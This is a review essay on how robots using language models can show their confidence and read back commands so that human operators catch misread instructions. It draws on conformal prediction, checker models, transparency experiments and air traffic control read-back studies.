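A robot can display its confidence as well as its reasons, but a model's raw probabilities are often far too high. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses past cases to determine when a robot is confident enough to act. In one example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one.

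The method is called conformal prediction, and it works like this:

1. A language model lists possible actions as multiple-choice options and gives each a probability.
2. The designers collect past commands for which they know the right option, and note the probability the model gave it.
3. They set a threshold that the right option rarely fell below.
4. For a new command, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. It acts if exactly one remains and asks for help otherwise.

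Suppose the designers have nine past commands, and the model gave the right options probabilities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.41 and 0.24. They are willing to lose the right option 10% of the time. With n past cases and an allowed error rate of ε, the threshold is the k-th lowest probability, where

k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋ = ⌊0.1 × 10⌋ = 1

The threshold is therefore the lowest value, 0.24. The operator now gives three commands, meaning the red cup each time:

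| Red cup | Blue cup | Mug | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.05 | Red cup | Takes the red cup |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Red cup, blue cup | Asks |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | Blue cup | Takes the blue cup without asking |

The guarantee assumes that the new command comes from the same mix as the nine old ones. The probability the robot assigns to the new command's right option is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It ranks last one time in ten, so the robot keeps the right option at least 90% of the time. The third command in the table is one of the errors the guarantee allows.

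The 90% applies to all commands together, including those the robot asks about. Suppose the robot asks about 40 of 100 commands and acts without asking on the other 60. It keeps the right option in all 40 cases where it asks, but gets 10 of the other 60 wrong. It has then kept the right option 90 times out of 100, which meets the guarantee, but one in six of the actions it took without asking was a misreading. An operator who thinks "90% guaranteed" describes those actions will trust them too much.

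The guarantee also assumes that future commands resemble past ones, which may not hold in a new kitchen or with a user who has different habits. For the finished task to succeed at the guaranteed rate, the person also has to answer the robot's questions correctly, and the arm has to carry out the chosen option. The experiments on VLAs show that the arm can fail to do so.

Conformal prediction does not need a well-calibrated model, but a robot with a bad model asks many more questions. If the model often gives the right option almost no probability, the threshold falls close to zero, and the robot has to ask about nearly everything.

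In the later paper *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac give the language model examples of sound reasoning about similar commands before it rates the options. Combined with conformal prediction, this led to fewer unnecessary questions and kept the statistical guarantee. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo sets the threshold using the lowest probability the model gave to a right option at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

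### Programs that check the robot

A designer can add a separate checker instead of relying on the robot's account of itself. *Guardian*, a vision-language model, examines the plan before the robot starts and images from before and after each step. It describes the input, reasons about it and gives a verdict.

| | Checking the plan | Checking a completed step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objects caught | 63% | 85% |
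| Wrong places or states caught | 90% | 61% |
| Correct cases flagged by mistake | 8% | 9% |

Among plan errors, Guardian was worst at catching wrong objects, the kind of misreading an operator would most want to catch before the arm moves. It did much better on errors that break a plan's structure, catching every plan with contradictory steps and 88% of plans with steps in the wrong order.

The researchers also examined Guardian's reasoning on 100 samples from each of three datasets. Its verdict always matched its written analysis. When Guardian was wrong, the error usually began in its description of the images (75%, 68% and 93% of errors in the three datasets) rather than in its reasoning about them. A well-written explanation from a checker may therefore rest on a mistake about what the images show.

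A good checker can help a robot complete more tasks. In tests on a real arm, the robot tried again when Guardian, a specially trained checker, reported an error. With Guardian, it completed 44 of 60 normal runs, compared with 34 without a checker. When people moved objects or swapped in wrong ones during the task, it completed 38 of 60 runs instead of 9. A poor checker can be worse than none. With the same underlying model but without Guardian's special training, the robot completed 28 of 60 normal runs.

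*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) checks plans using text alone. A language model first translates the task into temporal logic. It then examines each action in the plan along with a few steps on either side, and decides whether to keep, move or remove the action, or add a missing one before it.

On household tasks, the checker reduced average ordering errors per plan from 16.48 to 9.47, but missing actions barely changed, from 10.28 to 10.17. The ordering score compares plans position by position, so one extra step near the start can make every later step count as an error. The original plans also came from a very small language model, and a modern planner would probably make fewer errors for the checker to fix.

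The lack of progress on missing actions matters more for misreadings, because a dropped condition such as "once it's dry" shows up as a missing step. Translating the command into logic doesn't necessarily help. For making tea, the paper gives the formula

`F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)`

This requires each action to happen at some point, but not in any particular order, so a robot could serve the tea before heating the water. VerifyLLM also edits the plan. An operator would need to see those edits, because a program that misreads the command could make a correct plan wrong.

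### Sending the operator only the doubtful cases

Checkers make too many mistakes to replace the operator, but they could help the operator decide which commands to check. The earlier invented example shows when this might save time. Each check takes the operator 3 seconds and has an 80% chance of catching a misreading. The operator also wrongly rejects 2% of the correct readings they check. A missed misreading wastes 120 seconds, and a wrong rejection wastes 10. Suppose the operator checks only the commands that a program flags, and that the program flags 63% of misreadings and 8% of correct readings, as Guardian does on plans with wrong objects.

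| Commands misread | Seconds lost per 100 commands, no checks | Checking every command | Checking flagged commands only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,200 | 558 | 637 |
| 1 in 100 | 120 | 344 | 87 |

When the robot often misreads commands, the operator should check every command, because the program that flags likely misreadings misses too many of them. When misreadings are rare, checking every command wastes time, but checking only the flagged ones is still worthwhile. Checking only flagged commands lowers the misreading rate at which checking becomes worthwhile from about 3.3% of commands to about 0.4%.

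These figures leave out the time the program takes. Guardian needs 4.3 seconds per check on a high-end processor, or 0.68 seconds in a version that skips the written reasoning and is one or two percentage points less accurate. If the robot has to wait, even the fast version adds 68 seconds per 100 commands, which is more than the time saved when the robot misreads 1 command in 100. To avoid this delay, the program would have to run while the robot was doing something else, such as finishing the previous task.

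At that error rate, only about 1 in 14 flagged commands is a misreading, so operators may dismiss flags without looking. They may also stop watching the arm when there is no flag, even though the program misses more than a third of misreadings.

The program also has only the words it receives, so it can't detect a misheard word or determine which of two cups the operator meant. Ambiguous commands therefore need an outline or a specific read-back even when the checker finds nothing wrong.

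## Experiments on how much detail to show and what it costs in workload

A program that flags doubtful commands reduces how often the operator has to check. The designer still has to decide how much to show at each check. The display could give only the action the robot has chosen, or add the reasons for it, the predicted result and a confidence level. More detail might expose more misreadings, but it also gives the operator more to read. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from military simulations in which one person supervises several unmanned vehicles and accepts or rejects plans proposed by a software agent.

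### Three levels of detail

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort the information an agent can show into three levels. The levels draw on research into situation awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The vehicle screens below are based on their examples, and the last column applies the levels to a robot that has misread "put the red cup on the upper shelf".

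| Level | Example screen for unmanned vehicles | Example for the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the agent is doing and plans to do | A map shows the proposed route as a dashed line, which turns solid when the operator confirms it | "I will put the blue cup on the lower shelf." |
| 2. Why | The size of each vehicle's icon shows how soon it could arrive, and its opacity shows how well it suits the task | "I chose the blue cup because it is the closest." |
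| 3. What it expects and how sure it is | The route has a margin on each side, which widens where the vehicle may stray from it | "The cup will lie on its side. I am 85% sure this is what you want." |

Level 1 is enough for a wrong cup or shelf, because the operator can see the mistake without knowing why the robot made it. Level 2 can help the operator work out how to correct the robot. Level 3 can expose an unstated assumption, for example that the cup may lie on its side. The levels don't depend on one another, and Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3.

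They predicted that workload would rise with the amount of detail, though software could offset some of the increase by doing calculations for the operator, such as estimating a plan's chance of success. They did not expect detail always to increase trust, since people should trust an agent less if the detail reveals that it is unreliable.

### How close rejecting a plan is to catching a misreading

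In these simulations, the operator accepts or rejects a plan that may be right or wrong, which gives the same four outcomes as a test with misread commands. The labels differ because Chen and colleagues treat accepting a plan as the positive response, whereas a study of misreadings would use stopping the robot.

| Plan | Operator | Label in the 2014 model | Label when counting stops |
|---|---|---|---|
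| Right | Accepts | Hit | Correct reading left alone |
| Right | Rejects | Miss | False alarm |
| Wrong | Accepts | False alarm | Missed misreading |
| Wrong | Rejects | Correct rejection | Hit |

The sensitivity score d′ is the same whether it is calculated from the plans operators accept or the plans they stop. For example, an operator who accepts 90% of right plans and 30% of wrong ones stops 10% of right plans and 70% of wrong ones, and both pairs of rates give a d′ of about 1.81.

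In the model's fifth outcome, the operator rejects a wrong plan but replaces it with another wrong one. The robot equivalent is an operator who stops the arm and then repeats "the cup" when there are two cups on the table.

A plan that does not fit the commander's intent is the closest match to a misread command. The plan may be feasible and well reasoned, but the agent has missed something the operator knows about the purpose of the mission. In both cases, the operator has to check the plan against that knowledge.

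These simulations only partly match the problem of a misread command. The agent usually has the right general goal but chooses a poor way to reach it, perhaps because it lacks an intelligence report. To notice this, the operator may have to weigh speed, fuel and sensors, whereas someone who asked for the red cup can see at a glance that the robot has brought a blue one. Extra detail should therefore help more in the simulations than with a simple misread command. The simulations are a better guide to commands where a mistake is hard to spot, such as "put the cup somewhere safe".

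### Experiments that added one level at a time

The IMPACT project, funded by the US Department of Defense, developed an agent that proposes plans for several unmanned vehicles at once. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested how much detail the agent's operators need, using a simulated agent and college students. The agent suggested vehicles and routes, and the student decided which plan to carry out.

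*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reviews this experiment, a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, and a study by Selkowitz and colleagues of a robot that carries supplies for soldiers. In the Selkowitz study, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display.

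| Experiment | Detail compared | Best result | Response time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado | Level 1; levels 1 and 2; all three with uncertainty | All three levels | No increase | No increase |
| Stowers | Levels 1 and 2; all three without uncertainty; all three with uncertainty | All three with uncertainty | Increased with detail | No increase |
| Selkowitz | Level 1; levels 1 and 2; all three without uncertainty; all three with uncertainty | All three, with no further gain from uncertainty | Not given | No difference |

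In the Mercado experiment, students who saw the most detail were best at accepting the agent's correct recommendations and rejecting its incorrect ones. This implies that they were better at telling the two apart (a higher d′), not just more willing to say "no". The 2018 review gives no acceptance or rejection rates, so it doesn't show how large the gain was.

The difference in response times may come from the layout. The first experiment showed much of the detail on the map through the appearance of the vehicles, along with some text and a pie chart. Stowers and colleagues moved most of it to a separate area below the map, with text and sliding scales. Their participants had to look back and forth between the map and this area, which could take longer even if the content were the same. Stowers and colleagues also tested uncertainty as a separate addition, so the two experiments are not exactly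 comparable.

Selkowitz and colleagues asked participants questions about the robot and did not have them reject any plans. People understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display showed what the robot expected to happen as well as its reasons, rather than the reasons alone. The effects were modest, and the display accounted for about 6% of the variation in understanding scores. The study supports showing the expected outcome, but it cannot show whether people would have stopped a robot with the wrong goal.

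In all these simulations, the designers controlled what the agent displayed. A VLA's written reasons may have little to do with how it moves the robot, so the benefit of adding reasons may not carry over to a robot controlled by a VLA.

### A reason can help, and one more detail can undo it

Wright, Chen and colleagues tested whether reasons stop people from accepting recommendations without checking them, which researchers call complacency. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader recommended changes of route in one of three ways:

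| Condition | Example message |
|---|---|
| No reason | A route change is recommended |
| Reason | "Dense Fog ahead" |
| Reason and time of the report | "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour" |

In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but not about the proposed one. According to the 2018 review, adding the reason seemed to reduce complacency and improve route choices without raising reported workload. Adding the time as well removed the benefit, and results were about as poor as with no reason. The time showed how old the agent's information was. "1 hour" meant that the fog report was an hour old, but it is easy to misread it as meaning that the fog is an hour away or will last an hour.

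People reported more trust in the agent in the two conditions where they were more complacent and made worse choices, so a designer who measured only trust would have picked one of the worse displays.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and giving the reason no longer helped overall. People who described themselves as less prone to complacency coped well with the added detail, but it seemed to make the others perform worse. This result is probably more relevant to misread commands, because an operator who knows which cup they meant can already judge the robot's choice. An explanation such as "I chose this cup because it is within easy reach" could distract them from the choice itself.

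### What detail does to workload on average

On average, showing more detail has not raised the workload people report. Reviews that pool these experiments, including a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, associate more transparency with more accurate use of automation, but not with slower decisions or higher perceived workload. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a systematic review of the field and tests transparency in systems that steer ships away from collisions. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues describe one of these experiments in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, in which 34 ship navigators interpreted information from such a system. The dissertation concludes that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

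An average near zero can hide increases in some settings and decreases in others. Detail can reduce workload when it saves people from having to guess. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had 18 students work in pairs, using tablets to direct nine robots that moved objects to a goal. They compared four displays:

- no information from the robots
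- each robot's task and direction, drawn on the robot itself
- panels and a text log at the edges of the screen
- both of these together

Participants reported the most effort with no information and the least with the fullest display, but their ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly. The no-information condition is a weak baseline, since those participants could send commands but received no feedback through the tablet. *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also found lower workload with higher transparency when people supervised several agents. The robot that asked questions about ambiguous objects also reduced workload, compared with one that did not show what information it lacked.

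Detail can also add work. The 2018 review describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people classified targets with an automated aid. Showing them the accuracy and uncertainty of the aid's sensors improved their classifications and their trust, but they took longer to decide and their workload rose. They had to weigh the extra information before each answer, whereas the tablet display replaced work that its users would otherwise have done themselves.

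Questionnaires may also miss some of the added workload. In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) had eight people drive a simulated search-and-rescue robot while judging whether pairs of 3D shapes were the same. In one condition, a coloured "health bar" showed how badly the terrain and sensor faults were affecting the robot.

| | Without the bar | With the bar |
|---|---|---|
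| Time under manual control when the robot was in poor health | 45% | 65% |
| Mental demand (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Accuracy on the shapes | 94.6% | 90.1% |

The bar seems to have made people take over more often when the robot was struggling. None of the NASA-TLX ratings changed significantly, but accuracy on the shapes fell significantly, which suggests that the bar took some attention. With eight people and 13 comparisons, the drop could easily be due to chance. Even so, it is a reason to measure performance on a second task, because an operator who feels no busier with a new display may be missing something elsewhere.

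### Which details are worth their cost

A designer could ask how much each added detail tells the operator about the thing they need to judge. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, express this as a formula. The information bottleneck is a method for simplifying data while keeping what matters for a particular purpose. It looks for the simplified version Z that maximises

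I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

X is the full set of details, Y is what the person needs to know, and Z is the simplified version. I(Y; Z) is how many bits of information Z gives about Y, and I(X; Z) is how many bits of the original detail Z keeps, which the team calls complexity. The number β sets the penalty on complexity, so a higher β favours simpler explanations.

Suppose a table has eight equally likely spots for a cup, and the robot considers four of them safe. It can explain this with a map that divides the spots into areas, each in its own colour. With β = 0.2, the possible maps score as follows:

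| Map | Information about safety | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight areas, one for each spot | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.4 |
| Two areas, safe and unsafe | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.8 |
| Two areas, each half safe and half unsafe | 0 bits | 1 bit | −0.2 |
| One area for the whole table | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The map with two areas, safe and unsafe, gives the operator all the safety information they need with a third of the complexity of the eight-area map. The map with mixed areas is just as complex but gives the operator no useful information, so leaving it out would be better.

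Sanneman and colleagues tested whether the two quantities predict what people understand and how hard they find it. Participants saw maps that sorted squares or colours into one to eight groups. Some maps grouped them by how much an agent valued them, and others in ways that had little to do with the agent's values. Participants then ranked features by their value to the agent, drew the best path through a grid and filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. After exclusions, the grid and colour experiments each had 45 participants.

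The team measured how poor each map was by its distortion, the average squared error in the agent's values that remains when someone makes the best possible prediction from the map. These are the correlations:

| | Grid with random values | Grid with smoothly changing values | Colours with smoothly changing values | Colours with stepped values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and correct ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
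| Distortion and quality of the path | −0.68 | −0.63 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

People understood less as distortion rose, at least when they had to rank features. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, and it was significant in only one of the four cases when each was analysed separately. When the team combined the two tasks within each experiment and allowed for differences between people, workload rose significantly with complexity in both experiments.

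Distortion had no clear effect on the paths people drew in the colour experiment. Some participants found the best path by guessing. The explanation was also separate from the grid where they drew the path, so they had to translate one into the other. In the grid experiment, the explanation covered the same squares they had to cross. Putting detail next to the object it describes would spare operators the translation.

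The experiments had no wrong action for participants to stop, so they don't show how complexity affects the hit rate. The formula does suggest leaving out of a read-back any detail that adds complexity without helping the operator decide. If one cup is blue and the other is red, "the blue cup" is enough without the cup's exact coordinates.

### Detail under time pressure

Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024), in *Levels of explanation*, tested how much detail people want from a telepresence robot, which lets someone see and move around a distant place. Sixty engineering students steered it through a mock clinic to check on three patients. When the robot met an obstacle it couldn't pass by itself, it told the student how to drive around it:

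| Level | Instructions |
|---|---|
| High | Eight separate steps, such as "Turn left 90 degrees" and then "Move forward" |
| Medium | Four combined steps, such as "Turn left and move forward" |
| Low | One message with all four turns, given before the student started |

Half of the students had 70 seconds to pass each obstacle, and the others had no limit. Under time pressure, the medium level did about as well as the high level, and both led to significantly faster completion, fewer collisions and fewer wrong movements than the low level. Kumar and colleagues had expected the medium level to work best in this condition. Without a time limit, students made fewer wrong movements and had fewer collisions with the high level than with the medium one, but completion times did not differ significantly.

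The study did not measure workload with a questionnaire. The low-detail version also differed in timing, so students had to remember four turns while driving. The team did not test a version that gave all the detailed instructions at once because they expected it to overload people. The results may therefore reflect the effect of giving information in stages more than the effect of the amount.

The roles were also reversed, since the robot gave the instructions and the students sometimes misread them. The study suggests that, for a long job, a robot could read back each step just before starting it, so the operator doesn't have to check a whole plan against memory. But the operator would then catch a wrong final step late, so a short outline at the start would still be useful.

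### Adjusting detail to the person

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a system that adjusts how much detail it shows based on its estimates of a person's trust and workload. In an online game, participants searched buildings that might contain gunmen. Before each search, a robot recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds.

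The robot gave its recommendation with one of three amounts of detail:

- low: whether it had detected gunmen
- medium: the same, plus a bar showing the level of danger it had sensed
- high: all of this, plus seven thermal images from inside the building

The first experiment, with 196 people after exclusions, kept the level of detail fixed within each mission. People made the best decisions with high detail and the fastest ones with low or medium detail. The images let people check the building for themselves, whereas the bar only showed the robot's own judgement. In most situations, high detail was also the most likely to make a trusting person stop trusting the robot, which was useful given how often the robot was wrong.

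Under the rules of the game, the images could save at most 3 seconds per building compared with always following the robot. A person who always followed it would lose 9 seconds on average when it recommended light armour (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23) and 7 seconds when it recommended heavy. The robot made each recommendation half of the time, so that person would lose 8 seconds on average, while someone who always knew whether there were gunmen would lose 5. In the fitted model, people responded after about 0.7 seconds on average when their workload was low and 3.0 when it was high, so the effort of studying the images could slow them enough to use up most of the saving.

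The adaptive system treats trust and workload as hidden facts. It estimates trust from whether people follow the recommendation, and workload from how long they take to respond. It then chooses the amount of detail that should give the best total reward:

R = ζ × R(decision) + (1 − ζ) × R(response time)

The weight ζ sets how much good decisions matter compared with fast ones. At ζ = 0.5, the system never used high detail, because it caused too much delay. At 0.91 and 0.95, it used high detail when it estimated that the person was very likely to trust the robot.

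In two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people, the adaptive versions fell between fixed low and fixed high detail in both decision quality and speed. At ζ = 0.91, people made better decisions but took longer than with fixed medium detail. Adapting the display let the designers choose a compromise but did not combine the accuracy of high detail with the speed of low detail.

Response time is also an ambiguous sign of workload. An operator may take longer because the display is confusing, or because they are checking it carefully. A system that removed detail whenever the operator slowed down could remove it just as they were about to notice that the robot had misread a command.

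### Alerts for people watching several robots

An operator with several robots may not have time to check each one, so an alert could direct attention to the robot that needs it. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Show Me What's Wrong* with 22 people and analysed data from 21. Participants supervised three or six simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to stray from its path. Six seconds later, it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already redirected it. In half the sessions, a warning icon also appeared in a list beside the map.

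With six robots, the alerts helped people redirect a straying robot about 2.1 seconds sooner, and an average of 1.5 fewer robots stopped completely in each 2.5-minute session. With three robots, people reacted about one second sooner, but the number of complete stops did not differ significantly. People also reported a lower mental load with the alerts, which spared them from searching the map.

These alerts were always correct because the simulation recorded each robot's planned path and detected when the robot left it. A robot that has misread a command follows its planned path to the wrong place, so it would never trigger this kind of alert. An alert for misreadings would need a separate checker, which would miss some misreadings and raise some false alarms.

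### Ways to keep the cost down

Showing details only on request saves reading time, but the experiments by Schütte and by Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that people often don't ask. Kumar and colleagues describe a search-and-rescue study that compared robots that always explained themselves, explained only on request, left the information for people to look up, or never explained. The best approach was for the robot to volunteer a moderate amount of information.

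This evidence favours always showing the object and place the robot has chosen, and showing its reasons only when the operator asks for them. The operator can then see that the robot has chosen the wrong cup, for example, without having to ask, and can look up the reason when deciding how to correct the mistake.

Another option is to show more detail only when the robot is unsure. Some evidence suggests that people can use information about uncertainty. Chen and colleagues describe two studies. In an experiment by Rovira and colleagues, colours showed how reliable each of an automated aid's sources was. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people who saw the colours than among those who didn't. In an air traffic study by Bass and colleagues, showing the uncertainty graphically improved people's judgements, but adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly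 increase accuracy.

The difficulty is to get the robot to be unsure at the right times, as in the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues. A separate checker may be a better trigger, and an extension of the earlier invented example shows when it would pay. Suppose that reading the robot's reasons takes 2 seconds more per check and raises the share of misreadings caught from 80% to 85%. A missed misreading still wastes 120 seconds. If a share p of the checked commands are misread, the added detail saves 0.05 × 120 × p = 6p seconds per check, so it pays only when

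6p > 2, which gives p > 1/3

Showing the reasons for every command would save time only if the robot misread more than about a third of them, and few people would use such a robot. If the robot misreads one command in ten and a checker as good as Guardian flags the doubtful ones, about 47% of the flagged commands are misread. Showing the reasons for only those commands saves 2.8 seconds per check, and reading the reasons takes 2 seconds. If the robot misreads only one command in a hundred, about 7% of flagged commands are misread, and the reasons would be worth reading only if a missed misreading wasted about nine minutes instead of two.

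## Robots in use, read-back in aviation, and what the law requires

In most of these experiments, people spent a short session with a robot and knew they were there to judge it. Someone who works near a robot every day has longer to learn how it behaves, but also has other work to do and less reason to keep watching. Two field deployments show some of what changes outside the laboratory, though nobody gave either robot spoken commands. The best counts of missed errors in everyday work come from air traffic control, where pilots routinely repeat instructions back to controllers.

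### Five weeks with a robot on a ward

In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants in a rehabilitation unit. For five weeks, a wheeled robot patrolled the patients' rooms and sent alerts to the staff's phones when it detected someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open.

The staff repeatedly answered six multiple-choice questions about the robot, such as what it does after reporting a closed door and how it recognises a standing person. They also rated how sure they were of each answer. The team converted both measures to a scale of 0 to 1 and separated the features people had had a chance to learn about from those they had not. These are the averages for the 19 people who answered both before and after an introductory session:

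| | Tested understanding | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Features the session explained | 0.13 before, 0.42 after | 0.14 before, 0.53 after |
| Features it did not explain | 0.24 before, 0.30 after (not significant) | 0.16 before, 0.41 after |

The session made people feel they understood even the features it left out. People who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app also felt surer about features they could not have learned about (a correlation of 0.30), but their answers about those features were worse (−0.40). On features they could have learned about, confidence rose clearly with use (0.62), but test scores barely rose (0.10, not significant). These correlations come from 67 questionnaires, many from the same people, so they are less certain than the paper's p-values suggest.

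People who had worked alongside the robot for at least a month scored an average of 0.17 on features they could not have learned about. Choosing one of the five answers at random would give 0.20. Gebellí and colleagues think the wrong beliefs lasted because nothing the robot did corrected them.

An operator can see that a robot has outlined the wrong cup without knowing how it recognises cups, so low scores on such a test don't necessarily mean a low hit rate. The growing confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels sure of how the robot behaves may stop reading its display. If the robot then carries out a misread command smoothly, they have little reason to start reading the display again.

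### Reactions to a coffee-making robot

Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, placed a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no experimenter present. People ordered on a touch screen and watched the arm load a capsule, place a cup and press the button. The team programmed it to make occasional errors, such as leaving out the capsule, and it also made some unplanned ones. In total, 49 people took part in 39 interactions and saw 43 errors.

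People reacted visibly to 42 of the 43 errors. The difficulty is that they reacted in many of the same ways when nothing was wrong:

| Reaction | Share of errors | Share of interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot with their hands | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

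A robot that stopped whenever someone smiled or leaned in would stop constantly. Grimaces and attempts to help are much better signs of an error. But most errors produced neither a grimace nor a shocked expression, and some people who stepped in to help caused further errors.

The reactions were also slow, beginning on average 18.8 seconds after an error first became visible. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably raised the average. Even so, a robot that relies on such reactions to detect its errors may often finish putting the cup on the wrong shelf before anyone reacts.

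In groups, someone said something informative about 96% of the robot's errors, such as that there could be no coffee without a capsule, but people who were alone did so for only 15%. Many operators work alone, so a system that listens for comments could miss most of what they notice. Attention also faded with familiarity. Three of the seven people who came back began looking at their phones, reading the consent forms or walking away while the robot worked.

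Some participants also mistook a correct action for an error when the robot deliberately took two cups at a time so that the coffee would not be too hot to hold. An operator might likewise reject a correct action, and a brief explanation ("two cups, because it's hot") could prevent that.

Some of the same researchers had already built a laboratory system that used such reactions to detect errors, and tested it with 28 people in 2025. It combined facial movements and speech with information about the task. Participants viewed it more favourably than a system that waited for them to report an error. The hallway results suggest that the system would need much more contextual information in a public place, where people also react to their friends, their phones and passers-by.

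The errors that Stiber and colleagues describe were mostly failures of execution, such as a dropped capsule. If the robot had misread an order for dark roast as medium roast, every movement would have looked normal, and the customer might not have noticed until tasting the coffee. Stiber and colleagues also cite field observations from Japan, where people who work with coffee robots often encounter errors daily and have to work out the fixes themselves. These reports don't show how often robots at work misread commands or how often staff notice.

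### How often controllers catch a wrong read-back

When an air traffic controller radios an instruction to a pilot, such as a new altitude, the pilot repeats it. US rules require the controller to "ensure that items read back are correct". The controller corresponds to the operator and the pilot to the robot.

The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, has counted how often this check fails. Former controllers and pilots listened to recordings of ordinary traffic and noted every read-back that differed from the instruction. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered aircraft cruising between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered runways. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett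 and Han, 1996) covered aircraft approaching and leaving airports. The most recent count, *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017), uses recordings from June 2016.

| Recordings | Hours | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Left uncorrected | Pilot asked for a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, 1993 report | 47 | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) | 51 |
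| Tower, 1994 report | 48 | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) | 78 |
| Approach and departure, 1996 report | 48 | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) | 127 |
| En route, 2017 report | 10 | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) | 28 |

Across the reports, about 0.6% of instructions led to a wrong read-back, and controllers corrected 92 of these 136 errors, a hit rate of 68%. That is lower than the 80% in the invented example of the burden of checking, even though controllers are professionals whose job includes checking read-backs. The reports don't include how often controllers challenged a correct read-back, so they can't be used to calculate d′. A recording also can't show whether a controller missed an error or noticed it and let it go.

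In the approach recordings, controllers missed a much smaller share of errors in altitude (3 of 14) and radio frequency (5 of 21) than in speed (5 of 10) and heading (16 of 29). Heading is the compass direction in which the aircraft should fly. (The report's text gives 55% as the share of heading errors caught, but its table gives 55% as the share missed, and only the table agrees with the total of 32.) Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers catch more of the wrong altitudes and frequencies because they assign the same ones repeatedly. A controller may have chosen a heading for one aircraft a few seconds earlier, so there is less to compare it with.

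A wrong read-back can sound right. In one of the missed errors, a controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots. The pilot swapped the numbers, reading back a speed of 310 and a heading of 210, and the controller did not object. An operator could similarly miss the error if a robot read back "put the plate on the bowl" for "put the bowl on the plate".

In another exchange, the pilot got two items wrong, the speed and the air pressure setting for the altimeter. The controller corrected the pressure setting, which came last, and missed the speed. An operator who has just corrected a mistake about the cup could likewise overlook one about the shelf, so a robot should repeat the whole command after any correction.

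### What the read-back leaves out

Controllers can check only what pilots repeat. In the 1993 report, pilots gave a full read-back to 71% of en route instructions, 60% of approach instructions and 28% of tower instructions. About a third of messages in the tower recordings got only a word such as "roger" or a click of the microphone. Like a robot's "OK", these replies don't show what the pilot understood, so the table leaves out any misunderstandings behind them. Controllers caught 68% of the errors that read-backs exposed, so they must have caught a smaller share of all misunderstandings.

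The measured rate of read-back errors depends heavily on whether omissions count. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, analysed 51 hours of en route recordings and classed 71% of pilots' responses as faulty. Nearly all of these only left something out, while about 4% of responses contained a wrong or transposed item. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, cite a study of approach control in which 6% of read-backs contained errors and controllers left 92% of those uncorrected. They note that a different method of counting may explain the gap between this and the earlier figures.

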